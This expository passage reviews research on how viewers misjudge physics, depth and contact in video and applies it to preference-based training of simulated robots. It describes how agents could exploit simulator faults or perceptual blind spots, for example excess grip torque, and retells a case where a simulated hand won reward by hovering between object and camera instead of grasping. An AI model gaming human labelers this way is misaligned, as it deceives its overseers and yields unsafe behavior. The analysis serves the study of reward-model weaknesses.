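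When both balls leave a collision too fast, they have gained energy from nowhere, but people don't necessarily see this as a mistake. *The psychophysics of bouncing* reports that when a ball left the ground faster than it had hit it, this was a crucial sign to viewers that the ball was alive if they saw three bounces, but not if they saw only one. A hop half a meter high lasts about 0.64 seconds, so a 1.5-second training clip would show two hops at most. An agent also has motors, so it can legitimately bounce higher each time. Viewers who see an energy gain therefore have little reason to suspect the simulator, unless the gain happens in mid-air or to an object with no motor.

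### Throws by a person and by a ramp

Viewers can accept errors in one direction for one moving body and in the opposite direction for another. Vicovaro and colleagues recorded a man throwing a tennis ball overarm and underarm to someone 5 meters away, and transferred his movements to a realistic virtual character. They then changed the ball's release speed, but not the arm movement or release angle. Fifteen volunteers judged whether the ball's path was correct for the movement. They could handle a real tennis ball, and they watched from the side, with a clear view of the arm and the ball.

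In a later experiment, a ramp replaced the thrower. The ball rolled down the ramp and left it at the same speed and angle as in the human throw, and the researchers changed the release speed in the same way. Fifteen other volunteers judged whether the flight matched the descent. The table gives the average acceptance thresholds as percentages of the correct speed.

| Source of the throw | Angle of release | Too slow by | Too fast by |
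|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Overarm | 25.8% | 47.9% |
| Person | Underarm | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| Ramp | Same as overarm | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Ramp | Same as underarm | 38.8% | 14.2% |

With a human thrower, viewers accepted a ball that was much too fast but objected to one that was slightly too slow. With a ramp they did the opposite, and the reversal was strongest for the underarm angle. Viewers accepted a ball that left the hand 48% too fast half the time, even though it carried about 2.2 times the energy that the arm gave it and would go more than twice as far in an underarm throw.

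The researchers suspect that viewers weren't comparing the arm with the ball. In another experiment, they sped up or slowed down the throwing movement to match the ball's new speed, and the thresholds didn't change significantly. Viewers may have accepted any throw that landed within a believable distance, based on throws they had made themselves. A short underarm throw is hard to make at 51 degrees, the angle the man had used, so it looks wrong. Viewers accepted underarm throws that were up to 24% too short when the researchers lowered the ball's speed, and up to 48.5% too short when they made the ball leave the hand at a steeper angle instead.

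Viewers have no such memories to draw on when the ball comes off a ramp. Vicovaro and colleagues suggest that they rely instead on a general expectation that gravity is stronger than it really is, so a ball that drops early looks right. This fits the tolerance for strong gravity in the 2008 jumping study. But the two studies' results differ on another point. Viewers in the throwing study were no more sensitive overall to errors with a human thrower than with a ramp. The researchers think this may be because the wrist and fingers, which matter a lot when the ball is light, were barely visible. They cite earlier experiments in which people saw only the thrower's movement and accurately judged how far heavier objects (600 grams and 2.5 kilograms) were thrown.

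### Sliding feet and overlapping bodies

Viewers easily see some small errors. One is *footskate*, the animators' term for a walking character's feet sliding along the ground instead of staying where they land. *Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup* (Pražák, Hoyet and O'Sullivan, 2011) found that viewers could see slides of less than 21 millimeters in most conditions, and that they always preferred a corrected version, however large the correction had to be. This fits Troje and Westhoff's finding that viewers depend heavily on the motion of the feet.

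One way to fix footskate is to lengthen or shorten the limbs so that the foot reaches the right place. A more complicated method keeps the body's proportions by bending the joints to place the foot, then smooths the movement. Viewers preferred the change in limb length, although real legs don't stretch. Like labelers, they were stating a preference and not just reporting errors.

A moving camera may hide some foot sliding. *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* describes an experiment with graded amounts of slip, in which simple camera motion appeared to increase the amount needed for viewers to notice it. The camera in a simulation often follows the walker, so labelers might miss slips they would see from a fixed camera. None of these studies measured this with training clips.

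Viewers are worse at telling whether two bodies collide. In *Perception of collisions between virtual characters*, Stüvel, van der Stappen and Egges (2017) showed people pairs of characters that collided or narrowly missed each other. People judged 72% of still scenes and 68% of animated ones correctly, where guessing would give about 50% if both answers were equally common. They were least certain when the characters overlapped, and were biased toward answering that there was no collision. If labelers share that bias, they will often miss a robot's elbow passing through the edge of a shelf.

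### Glitches in generated video

The animation studies used small groups of viewers and errors that the researchers had designed. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested viewers on unplanned errors in AI-generated video. The researchers gave five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, a caption and the first frame of a real video, and had them generate the rest. They kept scenes whose generated versions had clear physical glitches, trimmed the clips to 4–8 seconds, and mixed them with an equal number of real clips.

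Sixteen untrained viewers made more than 12,000 judgments, about 750 each, of whether a clip looked physically realistic. They were told to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene.

The researchers scored the answers with *Youden's J*:

> *J* = share of real clips called realistic − share of generated clips called realistic

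*J* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is 0 if viewers accept both kinds of clip equally often and 100% if they never make a mistake. Viewers' *J* ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% for third-person video, depending on the generator, and from 48.4% to 61.8% for first-person video of kitchen tasks. The best machine judge reached only 19.1% for third-person video and 9.8% for first-person video.

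*J* is the difference between two rates, so different pairs of rates can give the same *J*. But because half the clips were real, viewers' overall accuracy can be calculated from *J* as (1 + *J*) / 2. The last two columns of the table show how many glitched clips viewers would have missed if they had accepted 95% or 80% of the real ones.

| Video | *J* | Right overall | Glitches missed if 95% of real clips passed | Glitches missed if 80% of real clips passed |
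|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-person, lowest | 24.9% | 62% | 70% | 55% |
| Third-person, highest | 37.1% | 69% | 58% | 43% |
| First-person, lowest | 48.4% | 74% | 47% | 32% |
| First-person, highest | 61.8% | 81% | 33% | 18% |

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, untrained viewers misjudged roughly a third of the third-person clips, compared with the half expected from guessing, even though the researchers had chosen the generated clips for their clear glitches. The study's claim that viewers "reliably detect physical inconsistencies" is therefore too strong for third-person video. It is more reasonable for first-person video, although viewers still misjudged about a fifth to a quarter of those clips.

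Viewers were told to let doubtful cases pass, which probably explains some of the misses. *J* depends on how willing a viewer is to object, even when *d′* stays the same. The cautious viewer in the earlier example, with 80% hits and 30% false alarms, has a *J* of 50%. The suspicious one, with 95% and 61%, has the same *d′* but a *J* of 34%. Someone with that *d′* who objected only when nearly certain might have 39% hits and 5% false alarms, which also gives a *J* of 34%. The standard theory behind *d′* predicts that all three would be right about 83% of the time if they saw a glitched clip next to an intact one and had to pick the glitched one. So the third-person viewers may have noticed more than they reported, and direct comparisons might reveal it.

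Viewers may have done better on first-person video because its glitches were more obvious. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the generators had less first-person video to learn from and handled the moving camera badly. Nobody controlled the size of the glitches, so *J* depends on the generator as well as the viewer, and the better results don't show that people see more from a first-person viewpoint. The same problem affects the finding that *J* was higher for scenes in which things changed quickly.

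In third-person video, viewers were generally better at spotting errors in how rigid objects move and how soft ones deform than errors involving heat or light. This is somewhat encouraging for robot training, since simulator faults mostly affect how solid bodies move and touch. But the most common third-person glitches in the full collection of generated videos were breaks in continuity over time and materials that changed in impossible ways. A physics simulator rarely turns one material into another and is more likely to get a speed or a contact slightly wrong, which may be harder to see.

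### How far an agent could drift

None of these experiments trained an agent. If the thresholds carry over, an agent that exploits a simulator fault should lose reward only when the error is large enough for viewers to object. The labels won't penalize smaller errors, so the agent could drift in whichever direction viewers tolerate.

Suppose a fault in the simulated grip lets a humanoid throw a ball underarm faster than its arm could. Labelers must choose the longer throw unless it looks impossible. Vicovaro and colleagues' threshold for a fast underarm throw was 48%. With that threshold, O'Sullivan and colleagues' curve predicts that 89% of viewers would accept a ball that is 20% too fast. The basic Bradley-Terry formula then gives the faulty throw about 2.1 points more than a throw without the fault, so training would reinforce the exploit. If the ball were 60% too fast, only 34% would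 accept it, and it would score about 0.7 points less, so training would discourage the exploit.

Viewers could judge the same fault differently on another machine. Only 25% of viewers would accept a ball that left a ramp 20% too fast at the underarm angle, but 83% would accept one that left it 20% too slowly. People tolerated extra speed in collisions and human throws, but added acceleration was the easier error to see in jumps, so tolerance of extra speed is not a general rule. To find out which way its agent was likely to drift, a team would have to measure thresholds for that body and task.

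Real labelers may well tolerate more error than these figures suggest. The viewers in the throwing and collision experiments were looking for errors, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors were looking for "better things". A labeler who notices that a throw is impossible may choose it anyway because it went farther. Asking about physical realism separately could help, at least for errors above the threshold.

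In a side-by-side comparison, viewers can penalize a fault only if one clip shows less of it than the other. Early in training, some clips will show the fault and others won't, so the labels can teach the reward model to penalize it. But if the policy adopts the fault before the reward model learns to penalize it, both clips in nearly every new pair will contain it, and viewers will have no way to vote against it even if they notice it.

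## How viewers judge mass, force and stability

Viewers can see a foot slide or a ball change course in midair, but they can't see mass, force or a robot's margin of balance (how hard a push it could take before falling). They have to infer all three from movement and shape. Psychologists call people's untaught judgments of how objects move, collide, balance and fall *intuitive physics*, and they have argued since the early 1980s about how people make them. Collisions are the clearest test, because anyone who knows the speeds before and after an impact can calculate the exact ratio of the two masses.

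### Two rules for colliding balls

Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, showed people simulated collisions in which a moving ball hit a resting ball of the same size, and asked which ball was heavier. They concluded that people rely on two heuristics:

- The ball that leaves the collision faster is lighter.
- The ball that bounces back, or veers off more sharply, is lighter.

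Both rules are often right. The trouble is that people don't combine them, and instead go with whichever cue stands out more. In the second experiment, 12 students judged four kinds of collision:

| | Balls leave at similar speeds | Struck ball leaves about twice as fast or more |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls move forward | 77% right | 83% right |
| Striking ball bounces back | 83% right | 62% right |

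In the last kind, the struck ball was heavier but also much faster, so the two rules gave opposite answers. Some students thought the striking ball was much lighter, others thought the struck ball was, and none called the masses equal. Individual students were fairly consistent. Each saw each of these collisions four times, and in 22 of 36 cases the student gave the same answer every time.

If labelers behave the same way, pooling their labels will make their disagreements look like random error, even though each person is following a steady rule. With only one or two labelers, what the reward model learns would depend on which rule they favor. This is an inference from the students' judgments of balls.

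In the first experiment, viewers made little use of the incoming ball's speed. When a heavy ball hit a lighter one, they were right 87% of the time if they saw the whole event and 94% if a screen hid the moving ball until impact. When a light ball hit a heavier one, they were right 60% of the time without the screen and 42% with it. The speed rule gave the right answer only when the heavy ball hit the lighter one. Gilden and Proffitt say these results don't contradict Kaiser and Proffitt's earlier finding that viewers are competent at spotting impossible collisions, because that finding came from a small part of the range of possible collisions.

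A head-on collision shows how the speed rule fails. Ball A has a mass of 1 kilogram and rolls at 4 meters per second into ball B, which has a mass of 1.5 kilograms and is at rest. The *coefficient of restitution*, the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they met, is 0.9. It would be 1 for ideal billiard balls and 0 for lumps of wet clay. Write *u* for A's initial velocity, *r* for A's mass divided by B's, and *e* for the restitution. Then

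> final velocity of A = *u* × (*r* − *e*) / (*r* + 1)
>
> final velocity of B = *u* × *r* × (1 + *e*) / (*r* + 1)

Here *r* is 0.667, so A bounces back slowly, at −0.56 meters per second, and B leaves at 3.04. B is more than five times as fast as A, so a viewer using the speed rule would judge B to be lighter, although it is 50% heavier. The rebound rule gives the right answer, but A's slow rebound is easy to overlook. Gilden and Proffitt cite a 1982 experiment by Todd and Warren with the same mass ratio and perfectly elastic collisions, in which viewers were right 48% of the time. They were right 75% of the time when the striking object had half the mass of the other, and 90% when it had a third.

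Viewers can judge mass even less accurately when collisions are less elastic. If the restitution in the example falls to 0.5, A no longer bounces back. It follows B at 0.4 meters per second while B leaves at 2.4, and the only conspicuous cue is B's higher speed, which wrongly makes B look lighter. Few objects that robots handle bounce like billiard balls. This suggests that when a sliding block sends a carton shooting across a table, labelers will tend to think the carton is light, and adding more labelers won't correct that.

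### Correct physics applied to uncertain perception

Some psychologists think people apply the right physics to blurry measurements, an account called *noisy Newton*. By conservation of momentum, A is heavier than B only if the two final velocities add up to more than A's initial velocity. In the example they add up to 2.48, which is less than 4, so B is heavier. A viewer can only estimate these velocities, partly from expectations. Slow objects are more common than fast ones, so the viewer tends to underestimate A's initial velocity, and the final velocities then seem too large by comparison. This biases the viewer toward thinking the striking ball is heavier, the same bias the speed rule produces.

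To separate the two accounts, Sanborn (2014), in *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects*, made one object vanish at impact. Sanborn reasoned that people using the speed rule, which compares the two final speeds, would have to guess when one was missing, while people using noisy physics could still work with the remaining information. Forty-two people judged collisions between two squares, one with 1.25 or 3 times the mass of the other. They were right 62% to 68% of the time, depending on which square vanished and how, which was significantly above chance in every case.

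Viewers also made large systematic errors, in the direction that the noisy Newton model predicted. In one perfectly elastic collision, a square struck another and then vanished. The striking square had four-fifths of the other's mass, but viewers chose it as the heavier one about 85% of the time. The struck square had left almost as fast as the striking one arrived, as one would expect if the striker were heavy. Even viewers who apply the right physics can therefore be consistently wrong when part of the event is missing.

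Sanborn's result is stronger evidence against the two heuristics than for an internal model of physics. A simple weighted sum of the visible velocities and a model that compares each collision with remembered ones also fit the answers well. The heuristics did poorly even in versions that used a typical value for the missing speed.

For training, the accounts matter mainly because they suggest different remedies. A larger or clearer picture should reduce the bias if it comes from blurry perception, but won't help much if it comes from a rule that ignores half the information. Familiar reference objects may help in either case, though a labeler who has never handled anything in the scene has none. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, people watched 24 collisions between a puck of unknown mass and two pucks they had already practiced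 with. They then adjusted how they shot the unknown puck, in line with Newtonian physics.

### Whether a stack will fall

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, extended the idea of noisy physics to more complicated scenes. They proposed that people run rough mental simulations, like those of a video game's physics engine, and base their judgments on the results. In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 randomly stacked towers of ten blocks and rated from 1 to 7 whether each would fall.

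The researchers then ran a computer simulation of each tower many times. In each run they shifted the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and added a force about as strong as a light tap. The average share of blocks that fell had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. The correlation was only 0.64 when the simulation used the true physics, without random shifts or taps. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "fall" or "stand", people were right 66% of the time.

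One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable. The noisy simulation did too, because nearly all similar-looking towers would fall. Battaglia and colleagues note that such cases may be rare in everyday scenes, where most things are clearly stable or clearly unstable. They may be more common in robot training, since an agent can find any posture that earns reward, including one that looks unstable to people.

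Seeing what happened to each tower after rating it didn't improve people's judgments over six rounds. A second group of ten people got no feedback and gave almost the same ratings. This suggests that a short training session with correct answers might not make labelers better judges of stability, although the people in this experiment saw only block towers.

People may not need a simulation to judge simpler objects. Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*, showed adults and children aged 5 and 6 an object tilted at the edge of a table and asked whether it would fall onto the table or to the ground. For an object of uniform density, the answer depends on whether its *centroid*, the average position of all its parts, is over the table. The 11 objects varied in height, base and centroid. People judged two objects alike if their centroids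 were equally high, even though their heights differed. Adults could also tell apart two objects of the same height with different centroids, but they underestimated the difference in tipping angle, judging it to be 3.8 degrees when it was 8.5. Children didn't see a difference between these two objects.

A statistical model given only the tilt and the position of the centroid, with no simulation of falling, reproduced the pattern of people's answers. It did not reproduce the tendency of both adults and children to expect objects to fall at smaller angles than they really would. This *safe-side bias* makes sense for someone standing near a shelf, but it would make a labeler score a robot too low when it leans safely.

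Memory may push judgments the other way. In *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026) showed people a tower for one second and asked them to rebuild it on the screen, without mentioning stability. People rebuilt 36 of the 56 unstable six-block towers as more stable and 9 as less stable. They rebuilt 18 of the 32 unstable four-block towers as more stable and 1 as less stable. The researchers had expected people to exaggerate how unstable the towers were.

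Part of this could be ordinary copying error. Most of the towers in the study were stable (72% with six blocks and 84% with four), so someone who forgot an unstable tower and built a typical one would usually make it more stable. But the copies were accurate overall, which limits how much forgetting can explain. If the bias is real, it should affect labelers more when they watch one clip after another than when they see both at once, because they have to remember the earlier clip. They might then give a near-fall in that clip too little weight.

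### Predictions that mental simulation cannot explain

*Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019) looked for errors that people should not make if they are running a mental simulation. A simulation has to keep track of every object, move all of them forward in time together, and give probabilities that add up, and the study tested each of these requirements.

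In the first experiment, 100 people saw an unstable ten-block tower and chose which of four piles it would collapse into. The other three piles had the wrong blocks, for example one too few or one of a different shape. People averaged 6.3 right out of 14, where guessing would give 3.5. They rarely noticed when a block had changed shape, getting only 19% of those questions right.

In the second, 60 people watched the first two seconds of a scene in which a red and a blue object were heading for the ground, for example as balls rolling down separate ramps, and judged which would land first. They averaged 4.8 correct answers out of 12, significantly worse than the 6 expected by chance. The researchers had designed the scenes to mislead, so that the object that was ahead or moving faster at the two-second mark landed second. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often people go wrong in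 ordinary scenes, but it shows that they can be wrong in the same direction about paths they can see clearly.

The third experiment used clips lasting two-thirds of a second in which a cannonball flew toward a falling sphere. People rated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and separately how likely it was that the cannonball would hit it *and* it would end up on the grass. The combined outcome can't be more likely than the sphere ending up on the grass, but people rated it 7 percentage points higher on average. Those who said they had pictured the events made larger errors.

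Supporters of simulation can reply that the first experiment tested what people can report about a simulation, not whether they ran one. That reply is harder to make for the second experiment, in which people only had to predict what would happen next. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) combines the two views. It points out that simulation does not explain some behavior in demanding or unfamiliar conditions, where people may use mental shortcuts instead.

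A labeler watching an unfamiliar machine for a second and a half is probably in such conditions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, which in principle avoids predictions. But it is hard to judge a stumble without predicting whether the robot will recover or fall. The second experiment suggests that viewers will favor the robot that is ahead when the clip ends.

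People generally judge realistic, moving scenes more accurately, but they often still make basic errors, according to Vicovaro's (2023) review, *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*. In one experiment, people tried to drop a real ball on a target while walking. About half let go directly above the target and missed, because the ball kept moving forward as it fell.

### One dimension at a time

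Watching movement corrects some mistaken ideas about physics. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation leads to accurate judgments when only one kind of information matters to the physics, such as an object's position or how its mass is spread out. They also concluded that this advantage disappears when several kinds matter.

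*Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays* (Proffitt and Kaiser, 1991) describes the experiments behind this conclusion. In one, people drew the path of a pendulum weight whose string breaks at the highest point of its swing. The weight is motionless at that instant and falls straight down, but many drew a curve. When they watched an animation of the curved fall, they saw that it was wrong, a judgment that only required following a single point.

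The motion of rolling wheels is harder to judge. A solid disk accelerates down a ramp a third faster than a thin rim, because less of its mass is far from the center. People generally thought this difference in mass distribution didn't matter. Twenty high school physics teachers could solve the problem with equations, but they did no better than other people when they had to answer without paper.

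In another experiment, viewers watched a spinning satellite open its solar panels, which should slow the spin, just as extending both arms slows a spinning skater. Viewers accepted the motion even when the satellite kept its speed or sped up, and objected only when it stopped or reversed. This is consistent with people's tolerance for errors in spin during jumps and collisions.

Proffitt and Kaiser report that people distinguish speeds of rotation almost as well as speeds along a line, so the problem isn't an inability to see rotation. They suggest that vision uses rotation to work out an object's shape and the movement of its center to work out where it is going, and that only the movement of the center is available for judging physics. Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, state the general rule that people can use only one salient dimension at a time in such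 judgments.

Almost everything about a robot with many joints involves more than one dimension. The mechanical power at a joint is the torque, or turning force, multiplied by the joint's speed of rotation. The torque depends on the mass, position and acceleration of every part beyond the joint, and on anything those parts touch. To compare the effort of two gaits, a viewer would have to calculate the power at every joint and add up the results. We infer that viewers will instead judge effort by one visible feature, such as how fast the trunk moves or how smoothly the hand travels.

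The contractors in 2017 may have done so well because they followed one marked point, which reduced the motion of a body with many joints to a kind that people judge well.

People are skilled at judging a weight by watching someone lift it, which seems to contradict the rule, since a lifter also has many joints. Gilden and Proffitt doubt that this skill is general, because nobody had established what information the viewers were using. Even if the skill is general, it may not extend to judging machines.

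### The missing torque penalty

For preference training, Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty that was a standard part of their robot tasks, which came from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of practice problems for reinforcement learning. They reasoned that torques are "not directly visible to a human supervisor", so a reward that included them would be a poor model of what people prefer.

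In the standard versions of the tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over or leaves a set range of positions. The researchers thought this would give the agent a hint about its goal, so they let the attempt continue and added a penalty to the task's reward instead. Labelers can see a fall, so it was reasonable to expect the agent to learn about falls from their choices.

Because the published scores leave out the torque penalty, they don't measure how much torque the robots learned to use. The case is direct evidence that experienced designers expected human labels to miss torque, but it doesn't measure how badly the labels miss it.

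Using more torque drains a physical robot's battery faster, generates more heat and wears down its gears. But if a policy is trained on labels that ignore torque, nothing in its training discourages it from using more torque wherever that produces some visible improvement, such as a slightly faster run.

### Errors to expect about grip, wear, energy and balance

How much a viewer can tell about a robot's forces from its motion depends on whether the robot is touching something. When an arm moves freely, its movement and the masses of its parts together determine the torques at its joints, so a skilled viewer who knew the masses could in principle infer something about the torques by watching. During contact, forces can cancel out. Two fingers pressing on a block from opposite sides can press lightly or hard without moving it, so even a skilled viewer could not judge the force from the motion.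 The predictions that follow are inferences from the perception experiments and from mechanics.

Viewers should fail most clearly at judging grip force. To hold a rigid 0.3-kilogram cup between two fingers, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 2.9 newtons. A gripper that presses with 30 newtons looks the same. Viewers will penalize a grip that lets the cup slip but not one that is too strong, so training on their labels should push the gripper toward squeezing harder than it needs to. The error should be smaller with soft objects, which visibly deform, but not with something like an egg, which looks fine until it cracks.

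Viewers will see a robot slam a drawer, but no single clip shows the gear wear that builds up over thousands of movements. Vicovaro's review suggests another reason they may miss wear. When one object hits another, people tend to notice the force on the object that was at rest and neglect the equal force on the one that hit it. This bias was weaker, but still present, when people judged realistic three-dimensional spheres. A labeler watching a robot hammer a peg into a hole may therefore overlook the force on the robot's wrist.

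Viewers are likely to misjudge energy use most when little is moving. Suppose a robot arm holds a 2-kilogram load 80 centimeters out from its shoulder. Ignoring the arm's own weight, the shoulder motor must supply 2 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 15.7 newton-meters, compared with 3.9 newton-meters when the load is 20 centimeters out. In an electric motor without a brake, the heat in the windings rises with the square of the torque, so the outstretched arm wastes about 16 times as much power, even though the arm is still in both positions. People might guess that the outstretched arm is working harder, because their own would be. Their experience of their own bodies helps them less with a crouching six-legged machine, or when the difference comes from fast, small corrections at many joints.

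If labelers judge stability from a body's outline, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest, they in effect assume that its density is uniform. They will then probably underestimate how far a bottom-heavy robot can lean and overestimate how far a top-heavy one can. For example, a robot with a base 40 centimeters wide and a visible centroid 60 centimeters above the floor would tip over at arctan(20/60), or about 18 degrees, if its density were uniform. If heavy batteries in the base lower the center of mass to 30 centimeters, it can lean about 34 degrees. Labelers would object to safe leans, and the safe-side bias would make them object even sooner. If heavy parts at the top raise the center of mass to 90 centimeters, the robot tips at about 13 degrees, and labelers may approve a posture that is close to falling.

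These angles apply to a robot standing still. A running robot is often off balance on purpose and stays up by placing its next foot in time, so judging its margin again requires combining several kinds of information, including its speed and how quickly it can step. A team could check the prediction by pushing the simulated robot at the end of each clip and comparing the hardest push it survives with the labelers' choices. If labelers consistently preferred the gaits that survived harder pushes, even after the team moved weight around inside an unchanged outline, they would be seeing more than the robot's shape.

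## What a single camera hides about depth and contact

A grip that is far too strong can look like a good one. In a case OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated hand earned reward without gripping the object at all, by moving between it and the camera. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and attributes the error to people watching from a single viewpoint. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth, and write that this addressed the problem.

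This is a direct observation from training, but OpenAI describes it in only two sentences and a short animation. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say how many people labeled the clips, how often training ended this way, or whether the hand learned to grasp once the lines were there. Nobody reported measuring how much the lines improved anyone's judgment.

It's also unclear when the viewers started making mistakes. Early in training, probably neither clip in a pair showed a grasp. A viewer who knew that could still sensibly prefer the clip in which the hand looked closer to the object. Enough of those choices would train the reward model to reward overlap on the screen, which the agent can produce by moving the hand between the camera and the object. The finished behavior may well have tricked the viewers, as OpenAI says, but training could have begun to reward overlap before anyone mistook it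 for a grasp.

### Why one picture says little about distance

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole, through which light travels in straight lines to the image. In this model,

> image size = *f* × real size / distance

where *f* is a constant that depends on the camera. Suppose *f* is 600 pixels. A gripper 5 centimeters wide at a distance of 1.0 meter is then 30 pixels wide in the image, and so is an object 6 centimeters wide at 1.2 meters. If both lie on the same line of sight, the gripper covers the object exactly, although they are 20 centimeters apart.

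Depth errors also change the picture much less than sideways errors. If the gripper moves 2 centimeters sideways, its image shifts by 12 pixels. If it moves 2 centimeters straight away from the camera, its image stays in place and shrinks from 30 pixels to 29.4. A viewer who notices changes of 3 pixels or more would catch a sideways error of half a centimeter but could miss a depth error of 11 centimeters.

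People judge depth from more than size. Someone standing next to the robot could also use both eyes and move their head. Neither helps a labeler judge the scene's depth on a flat screen, but several other cues remain.

| Cue | What it tells a viewer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The nearer thing hides the farther one | It gives the order but not the distance, so a hand can hide an object from 1 centimeter away or from 20 |
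| Cast shadow | How far an object is from the surface below it | The shadow is faint or missing, or the viewer matches it to the wrong object |
| Motion | Near things shift more when the camera moves, and a held object moves with the hand | The camera is fixed and the hand is still |
| Familiar size | A thing of known size must be at a certain distance | The viewer doesn't know how big the gripper or the object is |

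A viewer who knew what to look for could have used occlusion to spot the false grasp. When one finger is in front of an object and another is behind it, the object hides part of the far finger. It hides no part of a hand that merely hovers in front of it. But a fully visible hand doesn't prove that the grasp is false, because fingers that hold an object by its left and right sides are also in full view.

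### Shadows as evidence of contact

Shadows are especially useful for judging whether two things touch. Kersten and Mamassian, in *Cast Shadow Illusions*, describe them as a kind of "visual glue". A cup standing on a table meets its shadow. When someone lifts the cup, the shadow separates from it and its edge gets blurrier. Without the shadow, the cup's position in depth becomes ambiguous.

Kersten, Mamassian and David Knill showed how strongly a shadow affects where an object appears to be, using an animation of a ball crossing a box. In both versions, the ball took the same diagonal path across the screen and stayed the same size. When its shadow also moved diagonally, the ball appeared to slide along the floor to the back of the box. When the shadow moved horizontally, the ball appeared to rise into the air. Viewers largely ignored that the ball didn't shrink, as it should when moving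 away from them. *Perception of scene layout from optical contact, shadows, and motion* reports that the shadow determined the ball's apparent path even when changes in the ball's image size conflicted with it.

Most viewers still saw the two different paths even when a solid yellow slab replaced the shadow. Kersten and Mamassian suggest that human vision assumes the light source is stationary, and therefore treats a patch that moves in step with an object as the object's shadow. That assumption can be wrong. Kersten Lab's *Cast shadows, motion, and depth* describes demonstrations in which the light moved but viewers saw the object move in depth, even with extra cues that the light was moving.

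People are also bad at noticing when a shadow is wrong. Kersten and Mamassian show a photograph, taken on a gray day, in which a wet spot on the road looks like a man's shadow, so he seems to float. Viewers may also pick the wrong shadow when the sun is directly overhead, because the true one is then hard to see and another may be more conspicuous.

None of these viewers were labeling robots, but the findings probably apply to people who do. A simulator that draws no shadows removes one of the better cues to contact. A light that moves with the camera or the robot may be worse, because it shifts shadows for reasons unrelated to contact and might make a cup standing on a table seem to lift. Lighting is easy to fix in simulation. Kersten and Mamassian mention that surgeons' endoscopes give more useful shadows when the light comes from above the camera, and the same arrangement might suit a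 robot's workspace.

### When the camera moves

A camera that follows a robot makes everything on the screen move. To see where an object is going, the viewer has to subtract the scene's movement from the object's, and people do this inaccurately. Duinkharjav, Kang and colleagues tested this online in *Evaluating Visual Perception of Object Motion in Dynamic Environments* (2024), using 2-second clips, not much longer than those in preference training. Textured ground moved toward the viewer at 1 meter per second, 15 degrees off straight ahead. A yellow marker appeared for the last second, and viewers said whether it was moving left or right over the ground. On average, they saw no sideways movement when the marker was actually drifting at 0.15 meters per second.

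The researchers think viewers underestimate how far the scene moves sideways, so they subtract too little of its motion and attribute the remainder to the object. The error was about three times as large as in earlier virtual-reality experiments with similar scenes, where viewers had a separate picture for each eye.

Duinkharjav and colleagues then tried to correct the error in two realistic scenes, a golf course and a flight over a landscape. Twenty-two people watched each scene and chose the direction of a ball or balloon from seven options, ranging from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. The true direction was always 20 degrees to one side.

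| Scene | Average direction seen | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball, original camera | 9.1° to the wrong side | 29.1° |
| Golf ball, higher camera looking down more steeply | 4.8° to the wrong side | 24.8° |
| Golf ball, same higher camera, objects added behind the ball | 5.5° to the correct side | 14.5° |
| Balloon, original scene | 6.5° to the wrong side | 26.5° |
| Balloon, still clouds added | 1.8° to the correct side | 18.2° |
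| Balloon, drifting clouds added | 7.5° to the correct side | 12.5° |

Guessing would pull these averages toward zero, so uncertainty could explain some of the error, but not the averages on the wrong side of zero. The new camera angle removed only about 4 of the 29 degrees, and the added background helped more.

Real labelers might do worse. Before analyzing the main experiment, the researchers excluded 36 of its 78 participants, who seemed to be judging the marker's movement relative to themselves rather than the ground. The bias was stronger with them included. If the result carries over, a labeler watching a walking robot through a tracking camera could misjudge which way it has kicked a ball, an error that a fixed camera avoids.

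### Apparent contact, real contact and a stable hold

A labeler who asks whether a robot is holding something could mean one of three things. *Apparent contact* means the hand and the object touch or overlap in the picture. *Real contact* means their surfaces press on each other. A *stable hold* means that contact is good enough to keep the object in the hand when the arm lifts it. Robotics researchers usually score the stable hold. For instance, *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (2026) counts a trial as a success only if the gripper closes on the target, lifts it from the table, and holds it briefly without dropping it or letting it slip.

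In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability*, Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,000 grasps of 200 objects by a four-fingered hand and trained networks to predict from the last 3 seconds before each lift whether the hold would last. Using a camera and joint positions, the network was right 79.6% of the time. Adding touch sensors in the fingertips raised that to 83.6%. Always guessing failure, the more common outcome, would have been right 53% of the time, so the camera and joint positions were useful even without touch.

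The difference grew when the robot acted on the predictions. On 20 new objects, it lifted only when the network predicted success with high confidence, and otherwise let go and tried again. With touch, 82.0% of its lifts succeeded, compared with 71.5% without touch and 49.5% when the robot lifted every time. Even with touch, only 40% to 60% of its lifts succeeded with the three heaviest objects. The researchers suspect that the contacts were plausible but couldn't bear the load.

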